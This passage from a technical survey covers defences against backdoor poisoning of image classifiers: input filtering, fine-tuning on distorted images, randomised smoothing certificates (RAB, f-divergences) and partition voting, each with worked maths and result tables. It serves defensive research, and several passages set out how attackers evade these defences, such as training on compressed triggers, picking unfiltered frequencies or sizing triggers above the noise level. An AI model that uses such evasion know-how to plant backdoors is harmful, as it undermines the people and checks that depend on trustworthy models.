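A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, so it mainly disturbs small patches and isolated pixels. Patch size is the hidden parameter that matters most. A white 3-by-3 patch on a darker background supplies at most nine of the 25 values in a 5-by-5 window, so the median comes from the background and the patch disappears. A 5-by-5 patch fills the window centred on it, so the centre of the patch survives.

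The patch's position also matters. Many programs fill the part of the window that falls outside the image by repeating or mirroring the nearest pixels, so if the 3-by-3 patch sits in the corner, the window around the corner pixel contains only pixel values from the patch.

JPEG compression mostly disturbs faint, high-frequency patterns. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, computes the DCT of each block, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger at high frequencies. If the step size is 40 and the original coefficient is 0, a trigger that adds 15 is rounded to 0, while one that adds 25 is rounded up to 40 and becomes stronger. Whether compression removes a trigger therefore depends on both its frequency and its strength.

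*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) found that stronger compression of the training images substantially reduces the success of many invisible triggers. Routine compression for storage may therefore disable some poisoned data before training. However, this assumes that the compression treats clean and poisoned images alike. An attacker who supplies the compressed files can control which parts of an image keep their detail, and the victim's normal software will still open the files. Defenders should not rely on compression applied before they receive the data.

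Shrinking and padding makes the image slightly smaller and fills the border, usually at random, to restore the original size. This disrupts patches that work only in an exact position. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the standard version, ShrinkPad, reduced the attack success rate of single-target square patches from 98.5–100 per cent to 1.5–8 per cent. Watermarks still succeeded at least 99.5 per cent of the time, because most of a large pattern remains recognisable after a small shift. The defence therefore depends on two unknown parameters, the trigger's extent and how precisely the model learned its position.

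Random crops also work best against small patches, and their effectiveness depends even more on where the patch is. A 28-by-28 crop can be taken from 25 positions in a 32-by-32 image. A 3-by-3 patch in the middle of the image survives every crop. If the patch is in the bottom right corner, 16 of the crops remove it completely, eight cut off part of it, and one leaves it whole.

Random cropping, which is also commonly used to add variety to training data, can help the attacker. Nine of the 25 crops still show at least part of the corner patch. Over many passes through poisoned data, the patch will appear in several positions, and the model may learn to recognise it in all of them.

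### Fine-tuning on distorted clean images

The main method in *DeepSweep* avoids this problem by retraining on clean images. The defender starts with a backdoored model and 10,000 clean images, distorts the images heavily, and fine-tunes the model on them for five passes. The distortion combines six operations: a lens effect that bends straight lines, three kinds of median filter, random shrinking with padding, and a random shift, rotation and scaling. When the model is in use, every incoming image goes through a lighter transformation that uses only two of the median filters and the random shift, rotation and scaling.

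Fine-tuning trains the model to classify distorted images, so the defender can use stronger filters without losing as much clean accuracy. Qiu and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Treatment | Faint perturbation, CIFAR-10 | Watermark, celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 98.5 | 96 / 100 |
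| Heavy distortion at use only | 61 / 42 | 40 / 36 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.5 / 39 | 90 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning, heavy distortion at use | 79 / 20.5 | 84 / 1 |
| Fine-tuning, lighter transformation at use | 81 / 18 | 91 / 1 |

Fine-tuning alone removed the watermark backdoor, but a square-patch attack on the same faces still succeeded 100 per cent of the time. The full method reduced that rate to 1.5 per cent.

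Across eight attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 95.4 to 5.3 per cent, and average clean accuracy fell from 90.7 to 83.1 per cent. The 83.1 per cent figure is slightly generous because, for one attack, it includes the result with heavy distortion at inference, which was better than the result with the lighter transformation. Using the lighter transformation throughout would give 81.9 per cent.

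The method also needs a lot of clean data. Ten thousand images is a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and about 90% of the celebrity face training set, which has 11,070 images. A defender with that many trusted face images could consider training a model from scratch.

*DeepSweep* is close to a family-aware defence by design. Qiu and colleagues chose its operations by testing them on one attack from each of three categories: local patterns, global patterns and invisible perturbations. They then tested the defence on five other attacks, all of which used squares or watermarks. They expect it to work on variants within known categories but do not claim that it will work on new categories. They also exclude triggers that are ordinary objects, such as a particular pair of glasses.

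A defender with only poisoned data is in a weaker position. *GYM*, an earlier version of the work by Zeng, Qiu and colleagues, suggests applying the heavy distortion to the whole poisoned set and training from scratch. Its experiments cover only fine-tuning on clean images, so the low attack success rates do not apply to this case.

### Two defences based on Fourier heatmaps

Hammoud and Ghanem, in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2022), designed a frequency attack and proposed two defences against it. They assume that the user hands training over to an attacker. The attack starts with a Fourier heatmap, which shows the frequencies to which a clean model is most sensitive. For each frequency, they add a weak wave of that frequency to a batch of images and record the model's error rate. The trigger changes the most sensitive frequencies. On CIFAR-10,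 poisoning 1 per cent of the training images gave an attack success rate of 99.4 per cent with no loss of clean accuracy.

The first defence passes each image through an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a compact code and rebuilds it. It relies on the rebuilt image keeping the object but losing the trigger. With an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, this almost completely disabled the backdoor. The second defence is JPEG compression, which relies on rounding to damage the frequencies the attacker chose. At a compression level of 20 per cent, the attack success rate fell to almost zero. Neither defence requires knowing which frequencies the attacker chose.

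Both defences also rely on the model never having learned the trigger in its compressed or rebuilt form. When Hammoud and Ghanem included such versions of the poisoned images in training, the attack success rate stayed above 80 per cent even beyond 25 per cent compression, where clean accuracy had already dropped by 10 points. A defender who compresses a poisoned training set and retrains on it may cause the same failure by accident.

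The attacker needs more poisoned examples to achieve this robustness. With 0.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no defence applied when the model was used, the ordinary attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time. Including compressed versions in training reduced that to 18 per cent, and combining compression with the autoencoder reduced it to 3 per cent. With 1 per cent poisoned, all the prepared versions of the attack succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time.

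An attacker can also avoid the frequencies that filters remove. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain* (2023), Yue, Lv and colleagues chose frequencies that standard filters barely change, and reported attack success rates above 90 per cent with poisoned images that kept their correct labels. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes low-frequency triggers as a particular challenge for detection methods that filter images.

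### Results on current attacks

The broadest recent comparison is by Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*. They first tested ten transformations against five attacks, using 100 CIFAR-10 images and copies of them with the triggers added. Shrinking an image to half its size and enlarging it again reduced attack success the most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening.

Their full defence shrinks each incoming image by a random amount and uses a ready-made network to restore the detail. If the model's answer does not change, the defence removes one band of frequencies at a time and checks the answer again. This searches for the trigger's frequency, so the defender does not need to know it beforehand. The table gives averages over ten attacks, again with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

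| Images | No defence | ShrinkPad | *Lite-BD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93 / 100 | 70 / 39 | 88 / 7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94 / 100 | 28 / 45 | 73 / 11 |
| German traffic signs | 93 / 88 | 8 / 17 | 83 / 20 |

The low attack success rate for ShrinkPad on traffic signs doesn't show that the defence works, because the model could barely classify clean signs any more. Qiu and colleagues had measured 94.5 per cent clean accuracy for ShrinkPad on the same collection with a different network, so its results seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

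*Lite-BD* does better on average but still fails in some cases. On traffic signs, for example, an ordinary patch succeeded 54 per cent of the time. The search also relies on changes in the model's answer, which can change when a clean image loses detail, and this probably explains some of the lost accuracy. Miah and Bi did not retrain the models, and all three collections consist of small images.

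Filtering seems less effective on more demanding tasks. *BadDet+* (2026) studies object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. JPEG compression weakened the backdoor somewhat, but mainly at levels that also harmed performance on clean images. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) uses a physical object as the trigger for a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Even under strong compression or added noise, the attack success rate stayed at 87 per cent or more, while the robot still completed between 91 and 95 per cent of its ordinary tasks. Such filters keep objects recognisable so that the model can still do its job, and this includes the object used as the trigger.

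## Training on many randomly perturbed copies of the data

A blur or a moving average usually only weakens a trigger, and a model retrained on the treated data can learn the weaker version. Random noise has the same limitation, but it allows a defender to compute a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated budget. If a trigger is small compared with the noise, a noisy image with the trigger looks much like one without it. This limits how much the trigger can influence the result, and the defender derives the certificate from that limit.

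### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing began as a way to protect trained classifiers from small changes to their inputs. For any classifier and input x, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the classifier's answer, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer, A. Under the noise, the original classifier returns A with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B.

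Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to an input x. The noisy versions of x form a cloud around x, and those of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. Where the clouds overlap, the same noisy image could have come from either input, and the classifier gives it the same answer in both cases. The vote can therefore change only by as much as the clouds differ.

The worst case is a classifier that answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, shows that no other classifier does worse. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If δ has length t, the probability of A can fall at most to

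Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ ),

and the runner-up's can rise at most to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/σ ). So A stays ahead whenever

t < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Length here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The formula contains neither the model's weights nor the direction of δ. This suits a defender who knows the attack family, because they may be able to bound the size of a trigger without knowing its pattern.

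### Training and prediction as one function

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) and *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended this argument to backdoors. Both treat training and prediction as a single function f(X, y, x), which trains a model on images X with labels y and returns that model's prediction for a test input x.

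The argument about overlapping clouds works for any function and any number of inputs, so it still applies when the inputs include the whole training set. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the training set contributes about 154 million numbers, whereas an ordinary classifier takes the 3,072 numbers of a single image. But each draw of noise requires training a new model.

Wang and colleagues added noise to the training images, their labels and the test input. They used 100 images of the digits 1 and 7, with every pixel either black or white, and the noise flipped each pixel and label with probability 0.1. They trained 10,000 small networks. For 36 per cent of test images, they certified that the answer would stay correct after any two changes to pixels or labels, counted across the training data and the test image together.

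Two changes are enough only for a minimal backdoor attack, such as a clean-label attack that poisons a single image with a one-pixel trigger. An attacker who uses false labels needs at least three: one pixel in a training image, the label of that image, and the same pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues concluded that certification was possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

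### RAB step by step

RAB adds Gaussian noise to the training images but leaves the labels alone. The defender does the following:

1. Make N copies of the training set, with fresh noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value.
2. Train one model on each copy.
3. Compute a hash of each model's file, which is a fixed fingerprint of its contents. Use the hash as the seed for one noise pattern, and store the pattern with the model.
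4. To classify an input, add each model's stored pattern to it and let the N models vote.
5. From the vote counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the winner's probability and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's, at a chosen level of confidence.
6. Calculate the certified radius from p_A, p_B, σ and the assumed number of poisoned images. If the radius is at least as large as the assumed trigger, return the winning label. Otherwise abstain.

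The stored patterns help because the models were trained only on noisy images and do badly on clean ones. Each pattern depends only on its model, so adding it counts as part of that model's prediction and the proof still applies. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the patterns raised certified accuracy from about 20 to about 80 per cent at small radii.

### What the theorem guarantees

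The general theorem by Weber and colleagues treats the attack as a problem of telling two distributions apart. One is the distribution of the noise, and the other is the same noise shifted by the attacker's changes. Let β*(α) be the lowest rate at which any statistical test can miss the shift if it raises a false alarm with probability at most α. The winning label is safe if

β*(1 − p_A) + β*(p_B) > 1.

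A high β* means the noise hides the attack well. For Gaussian noise and changes of total length t, β*(α) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − t/σ ), which leads to the radius given earlier.

RAB uses a special case. Let δ_i be the attacker's change to training image i (zero for untouched images), and let Ω be the trigger on the test input x. The theorem requires:

- independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every value of every training image;
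- a label A that models trained on noisy copies of the poisoned data give to x + Ω with probability at least p_A;
- a probability of at most p_B, smaller than p_A, for every other label;
- changes to the training images that satisfy √( Σ‖δ_i‖² ) < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Then models trained on noisy copies of the unaltered images would also have chosen A for x + Ω. If the attacker adds one pattern δ to r images, the last condition becomes

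‖δ‖ < ( σ / (2√r) ) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

RAB's guarantee is that a model trained on the poisoned images and one trained on the clean images will classify the same triggered input, x + Ω, the same way. Ω can therefore be of any size, even much larger than the changes to the training images. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether x + Ω is classified the same way as x. If a patch covers most of a stop sign, a model with no backdoor may misclassify the sign too, and RAB certifies only that poisoning the training images didn't change the prediction.

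Another gap is that the comparison removes the triggers from the training images but keeps any false labels. This leaves only label noise from the attack, as summing over time does. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can still harm the model.

A defender who wants x and x + Ω to get the same answer can also add independent noise to the test input. With the same σ, the sum under the square root in the general theorem then gains a ‖Ω‖² term. If the attacker uses one trigger on 100 training images and on the test input, the sum has 101 equal terms instead of 100, so the maximum permitted trigger norm shrinks by only half a per cent.

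### A worked example

Take σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The radius for all changes together is

(1/2) · (1.28 + 1.28) = 1.28.

If the attacker changes 100 images equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 1.28 / √100, or about 0.128, per image. The general theorem gives the same limit, because both β* terms equal Φ(1.28 − t) and their sum exceeds 1 exactly when t is below 1.28. The sum is about 1.22 at t = 1, where the prediction is safe, and about 0.83 at t = 1.5, where there is no guarantee.

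On images with values from 0 to 1, 0.128 is a very small change. One pixel in a greyscale image could change by about an eighth of the full range. In a 3-by-3 colour patch, all 27 values could change by about 0.025 each, which is about six of the 256 levels. In an overlay on a 32-by-32 colour image, all 3,072 values could change by 0.0023 each, which is less than one level.

In the earlier attack with 500 patches among 50,000 images, each 3-by-3 colour patch can have a length of up to √27, or 5.2, so the total length can reach √500 × 5.2, or 116. To certify against this attack at the same vote probabilities, the defender would need σ of about 91, which is 91 times the range of a pixel value and would leave nothing to learn from.

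The shape of the noise also matters. Weber and colleagues prove a similar result for uniform noise on an interval of width w. It certifies a prediction if

1 − (p_A − p_B)/2 < Π( 1 − |δ|/w ),

where the product runs over every value in every training image, and any negative factor counts as zero. To match a standard deviation of 1, w must be about 3.46. With one poisoned image and a one-pixel trigger, uniform noise then certifies a change of up to 1.39, slightly more than Gaussian noise. With 100 poisoned images, the limit falls to 0.018, about a seventh of the Gaussian limit. And if any value moves by w or more, the product is zero and no certificate is possible, however confident the vote.

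### Certified accuracy and cost of RAB

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1 per cent of the training images for MNIST (60 images) and CIFAR-10 (50 images), and 1 per cent for ImageNette. They trained 1,000 models for each of the first two datasets and 200 for ImageNette. The noise had σ = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the others, and every trigger had a length of 0.1.

The table gives results for a one-pixel trigger, in per cent. The last three columns cover only test images on which the attack fooled an ordinary model, which would therefore score zero on them. Certified accuracy is the share of these images that RAB classified correctly with a large enough certified radius.

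| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images correct, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB | Triggered images correct, Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7 | 92.6 | 41.2 | 23.5 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9 | 56.7 | 42.9 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| ImageNette | 93.0 | 91.6 | 38.6 | 15.9 | 44.7 |

RAB lost little clean accuracy, though the ordinary model was already poor on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a four-pixel trigger and a faint overlay gave almost the same certified accuracy as the single pixel, as expected, because the certificate depends on a trigger's length and not its pattern. The detection method Activation Clustering offers no guarantee, but it did better than RAB on two of the three datasets.

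The number of models also limits the radius, because a finite number of votes can't establish that p_A is very close to 1. If all 1,000 models agree, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.9931, and the radius is about 2.5σ. With 200 models it is about 1.8σ. A radius of 4σ would take roughly 218,000 models that all agree. This limit probably explains why certified accuracy in these experiments fell suddenly to zero beyond a certain radius.

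A defender using a nearest-neighbour classifier does not need to train a model on each perturbed copy. This classifier compares an input with the training examples and takes a vote among the most similar. Weber and colleagues found an algorithm that calculates the exact effect of Gaussian noise on that vote in about 2.5 seconds per input. On a table of e-mail features for spam detection, it certified between 33 and 42 per cent of the inputs on which the attack had worked. On raw images it certified less than 2 per cent, because nearest-neighbour classifiers perform poorly on images.

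### Four budgets and random subsets

RAB's main weakness is that every model trains on every poisoned image. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with random subsets, so that each model sees only a few of them. They describe the attacker by four budgets:

- the number of training examples that the attacker may alter, m;
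- the largest change to the features of any one altered example, ε_f;
- the largest change to its label, which usually means whether the attacker may change it at all;
- the largest change to the test input, ε_te.

The attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete them. This assumption still covers an attacker who adds poisoned copies of images, as Gu and colleagues did, if the defender compares the poisoned training set with one that contains the same copies unaltered.

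For each model, the defender draws k examples at random, adds noise to their features, and may also replace some labels at random. The defender also adds noise to the test input, then takes the vote as before. If the attacker has altered m of the n examples, each model's training sample contains about km/n of them on average.

It is hard to prove anything about this procedure because there are n^k ways to draw the subset, each with its own noise distribution. Earlier proofs compared the clean and shifted distributions directly. This is practical only for simple kinds of noise, and each new combination of noise and attacker needed a new derivation.

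Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q,

D_f(P‖Q) = the average under Q of f(P/Q),

where P/Q is the ratio of their probabilities at each point and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If P and Q are identical, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is zero. With f(u) = |u − 1|/2, the divergence is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.

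To certify a prediction, the defender first finds the largest divergence that the attacker could cause if a subset contains s poisoned examples. The defender then averages these limits over s, weighting each by the probability of drawing that many, to get a single limit τ. Finally, the defender considers all vote probabilities within τ of the observed ones and finds those least favourable to the winner. If the winner is still ahead, the defender certifies the prediction.

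If the total variation distance is at most τ, no class probability can change by more than τ, so the predicted class stays the same when p_A − p_B > 2τ. With Gaussian noise and s poisoned examples, τ = 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1, where t = √( s·ε_f² + ε_te² ).

In this version of the earlier example, 500 of the 50,000 images are still poisoned, but they have their correct labels. Each poisoned image has a change of length at most 1, and every model trains on 100 random images with σ = 1. These 100 images include one poisoned image on average, and for 37 per cent of models they include none. The table shows what the defender can certify if p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, which means τ must be below 0.4.

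| Defence | Change to test input | τ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets without noise | None | 0.63 | No |
| Subsets with noise | None | 0.29 | Yes |
| Subsets with noise | Up to 0.5 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Subsets with noise | Up to 1 | 0.50 | No |

RAB on the full data would also fail, because the total change is √500, or about 22.4, and the radius is only 1.28. The defence works here only when it combines noise with subsets. However, the vote probabilities are assumed, and a model trained on 100 very noisy images would reach 90 per cent only on an easy task.

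Total variation keeps the arithmetic short but can give a smaller certificate than necessary. Rose and Oprea mainly use hockey-stick divergences, a group of f-divergences with an adjustable threshold. If the defender knows their exact values at every threshold, no method that uses only the two vote probabilities can give a larger certificate. For some kinds of noise, the framework has only upper bounds on them, so those certificates may also be smaller than necessary.

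### Earlier results and new measurements

The framework reproduces several earlier certificates as special cases. If every model gets the full dataset and the only noise is Gaussian, it gives RAB's certificate. With random subsets and no noise, it gives Jia, Cao and Gong's 2021 result for replaced examples, which comes from voting alone. It also matches *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022), which combines subsets with random replacement of feature values and labels. *BagFlip* limits the number of values the attacker changes, while the new framework can also limit the length of the change.

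For noise on labels alone, the framework gives the strongest certificate possible from the vote, but the defender has to train the models. For linear regression, a formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2020 avoids this training but gives a weaker certificate.

Rose and Oprea also derive a theorem by Saxena and colleagues (2026). Saxena and colleagues divide the training data into fixed groups, train one model on each, and add noise only to the test input. The defender can train the models once and reuse them for any number of certificates, although each certificate requires many predictions on noisy inputs.

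Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They tested clean-label backdoors on the digits 1 and 7, with changes of length up to 1 in both the poisoned images and the test input. RAB certified nothing useful once the attacker had poisoned more than 0.5 per cent of the training set, while the combined method still certified over 45 per cent of test images when 2 per cent was poisoned.

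The advantage of noise shrinks quickly as triggers grow. In tests on MNIST with no trigger present when the model was used, adding noise gave a substantially larger certificate than using subsets alone if each poisoned image was changed by a length of at most 1, equivalent to turning one black pixel white. At length 2, equivalent to four such pixels, the advantage was almost gone. A white 3-by-3 patch on a black background has a length of 3, so noise would probably add little against the most familiar backdoors.

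Label noise helped only in tasks with two classes. On the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificate to 3.5 per cent of the training set. In tasks with ten classes, adding label noise was no better than using subsets alone. A model can still recognise an image when all of its many pixels are noisy, but each image has only one label, which noise can make wrong.

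### Upper bounds in place of hidden parameters

The defender can use any of these methods without knowing the hidden parameters exactly, because the certificate covers every choice of parameters within set limits. The defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and, for the methods that use noise, on the size of the change. RAB uses both limits to decide whether to return a label.

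Knowing the attack family can limit the size of the change, though the limit may be uncomfortably large. A colour patch of up to 5 by 5 pixels has a Euclidean length of at most √75, or about 8.7. An overlay that makes up at most 20 per cent of a 32-by-32 image can change every value by 0.2, which gives a length of up to about 11. The overlay may be much harder to see, but it counts as the larger attack under a certificate based on Euclidean length. Changes in timing can be even longer. Moving one event from an otherwise empty position to another changes two counts by 1, so moving 10,000 such events gives a length of about 141, although summing over time would erase the change.

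The defender can infer less from the attack family about the number of poisoned examples. A limit on that number has to come from other information, such as how much of the data came from sources the defender doesn't trust.

If the defender sets a limit too low, the certificate is void, and the defender cannot detect the mistake from the vote. In the RAB example, suppose the defender assumes at most 100 poisoned images and a trigger of length 0.1. The radius is 0.128, which is larger than the trigger, so RAB certifies its label. If the attacker has actually poisoned 400 images, the total change is 2, but the certificate covers only 1.28. In the worst case, models trained on the unaltered images would have given the winning label only 24 per cent of their votes.

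Training on random subsets also requires a correct limit on the number of poisoned images. In the example with noise and an unchanged test input, increasing that number from 500 to 1,000 raises τ from 0.29 to 0.46, and the certificate fails.

An attack that exceeds the budget may still fail. Weber and colleagues prove that beyond the budget, the prediction changes for at least one learning method, but the defender's method may well be less fragile. In their experiments, RAB classified far more triggered images correctly than it could certify.

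Setting the limits too high forces the defender to either add more noise, which lowers accuracy, or abstain more often. But with Rose and Oprea's method, the defender can calculate after training every combination of limits that a given vote supports, such as many faintly altered examples or a few strongly altered ones. Only the amount of noise and the size of the subsets have to be fixed before training. If the defender can't limit the size of the trigger at all, Rose and Oprea recommend dropping the noise on features and relying on subsets.

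### Smoothing a finished model

The recipient of a finished model can't add noise to its training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) propose adding noise only when the model is in use. They also prove that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, so they wanted a defense that works without detection.

The recipient evaluates the model at many random points around each input and averages the outputs. This needs no retraining, and each input requires many evaluations of one model instead of thousands of training runs.

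The averaging limits how much a small trigger can change the average output, however the attacker built the model. If the model's output always lies between 0 and 1, a trigger of length t can change the average by at most 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1. This bound is about 0.04 when t is a tenth of σ, 0.38 when t equals σ, and 0.87 when t is three times σ.

Smoothness alone doesn't make a model accurate, since the average of wrong answers is still wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the task's correct output varies smoothly enough with the input. If the delivered model approximates that output well on ordinary inputs, the averaged model also approximates it well. Earlier work on randomised smoothing made assumptions about the network, which can't be relied on when the network comes from an attacker.

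This defence reverses RAB's requirements. The attacker may have done anything during training, but the trigger on the test input must be small. As with RAB, the recipient needs an upper limit on a hidden parameter and must choose σ well above it. A larger σ also makes the model less accurate.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. If the recipient uses σ = 0.5, for example, the attacker could choose a 3-by-3 colour patch of length 5.2. Because that is more than ten times σ, the patch remains clearly visible in almost every noisy copy, and the attacker can train the model to respond to it there. An attacker who knows the type of noise can also adapt how many values the trigger changes. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would also make the model useless on clean inputs.

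## Voting among models and combining updates

Unlike adding noise, voting can protect against triggers of any size, provided the defender limits how many models train on each poisoned example. If 50 models train on separate data, one added example can corrupt at most one of them, however bright its patch, and the other 49 can outvote it.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a defence with a certificate. The defender does the following:

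1. Choose the number of parts, k, and a hash function that turns the contents of each training example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Divide each hash by k and use the remainder as the number of the part. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 301,207 goes into part 7.
3. Sort the examples in each part into a fixed order, then train one model per part with a fixed random seed.
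4. To classify an input, let the k models vote and return the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the label that comes first in the list of classes.

Which part an example goes into must depend on that example alone. If the defender assigned images to parts in turn, an attacker who inserted one image at the front would move every later image to a different part and could change all 50 models. The fixed order and seeds also matter, because without them a model could change its vote between two training runs on the same data.

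The certificate follows from counting votes. Adding one poisoned example changes one part, which changes one model and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner, A, to the runner-up, B. A loses one vote and B gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. If A has n_A votes and B has n_B, then after r such changes the lead is still at least

n_A − n_B − 2r.

A keeps winning while this is above zero, or while it equals zero and A comes before B in the list. The defender repeats the calculation for every other label and takes the smallest r.

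Suppose 32 of the 50 models vote for A, 12 for B and the other six for various labels. A leads by 20 votes, so switching ten votes from A to B would tie them at 22. The result therefore stays the same with up to ten poisoned examples if A wins ties, and up to nine if B does.

These figures assume that the attacker adds examples. Altering an existing image usually changes its hash, which moves the image from one part to another and can change two models. The result of the same vote is then guaranteed against only five altered images, or four if a tie would go against A. A defender could avoid this reduction by hashing something the attacker can't change, such as a file number the defender assigned.

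The defender sees only the vote of models trained on suspect data, but the argument still applies because it takes as many changes to turn the suspect training set into the clean one as the reverse. If the suspect models vote 32 to 12 for A and the attacker added at most nine examples, models trained without those examples would also have chosen A.

### Ten poisoned images against five hundred

In the attack described at the start, the attacker stamped a patch on 500 of 50,000 images, a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. The vote of 32 to 12 withstands only 10 poisoned images, even if the attacker adds them instead of altering existing ones. A unanimous vote of 50 models would withstand only 25. With 500 poisoned images spread over 50 parts, each part contains ten on average, and the chance that a given part contains none is about 1 in 24,000.

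The defender needs at least 1,000 models, each trained on about 50 images, to certify any prediction against 500 added images. Levine and Feizi tried this on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives the number of training examples an attacker can add or remove with at least half of the test images still provably classified correctly.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model (per cent) | Clean accuracy of the vote (per cent) | Changes survived |
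|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on only 20 images each can vote well, and the vote stays correct on half of the test digits when an attack adds nearly 1 per cent to the training set. On photographs, splitting the training set into more parts made the certificate smaller, because the models became too inaccurate to agree. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images before any attack.

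Levine and Feizi got much better results against attackers who change only labels. In their method for this case, each model learns from all the images without their labels and uses only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89 per cent, and half of the test images were still classified correctly despite 392 false labels. But the method requires trustworthy images, which it doesn't have when an attacker stamps patches on them.

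### The assumption about clean models

Like RAB's certificate, the vote certificate shows only that the poisoned examples did not change the answer. The trigger itself may still have changed it. For voting to defend against backdoors, adding the trigger to an input must not be enough for the attacker to succeed when no training data is poisoned, an assumption stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023).

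Whether this assumption holds depends on the attack family. The timing triggers of Riaño and colleagues rarely fooled a clean network on N-MNIST, but a patch that hides most of a road sign might fool one. A defender who knows the family and has some trusted data can test the assumption by training a model on that data and applying many triggers from the family to the model's inputs.

Otherwise, knowing the attack family adds little here. The certificate holds for every pattern, size, position and target label, so the number of poisoned examples is the only hidden parameter the defender has to limit.

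### Bagging and collective certificates

Bagging is an older method in which each model trains on its own random sample of the data, so one example can reach several models. The subsets without noise in Rose and Oprea's work are a form of bagging. If each model draws 1,000 of the 50,000 images, ten poisoned images reach about 18 per cent of the models. In Deep Partition Aggregation, ten added images reach at most ten of the 50 parts, or 20 per cent, so the protection is similar.

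Bagging has an advantage against altered images, because altering an image doesn't change which models draw it. With vote shares of 64 and 24 per cent, as in the example, the result would survive 11 altered images instead of four or five. This assumes the defender knows the shares exactly, but in practice, as in RAB, the defender must estimate them from the votes, which takes far more than 50 models. Levine and Feizi report that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their certificates for the median test image were larger than those published for bagging.

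Both kinds of certificate treat each test input separately, as though the attacker could choose new poisoned examples for every input. But a backdoor attacker has to use one poisoned training set for all of them, so a collective certificate bounds how many predictions in a group a single poisoned set can change.

Suppose three models vote on three test inputs, and models 1 and 2 are right on the first, models 2 and 3 on the second, and models 1 and 3 on the third. Each vote is correct by two to one, so one poisoned example can overturn any of them, and none of the three predictions can be certified individually. But poisoning model 1 can't change the second prediction, because model 1 was already wrong there. Each of the other two models is also wrong on one input, so at least one of the three predictions survives any single poisoned example. Wang and Feizi mention Hash Bagging, a 2022 method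 designed to improve this collective robustness.

They also describe a variant that groups the data by when it was collected and certifies predictions against attacks that start too late or are too short to change them. This could suit a defender who knows when a suspicious source began to supply data.

### Cost, accuracy and attacks beyond the certificate

Wang and Feizi tested Deep Partition Aggregation on a much larger task, the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Training many models takes less compute than it might seem, because together they process each image only once per pass. Using them takes more compute than using a single model, because every model has to process every input.

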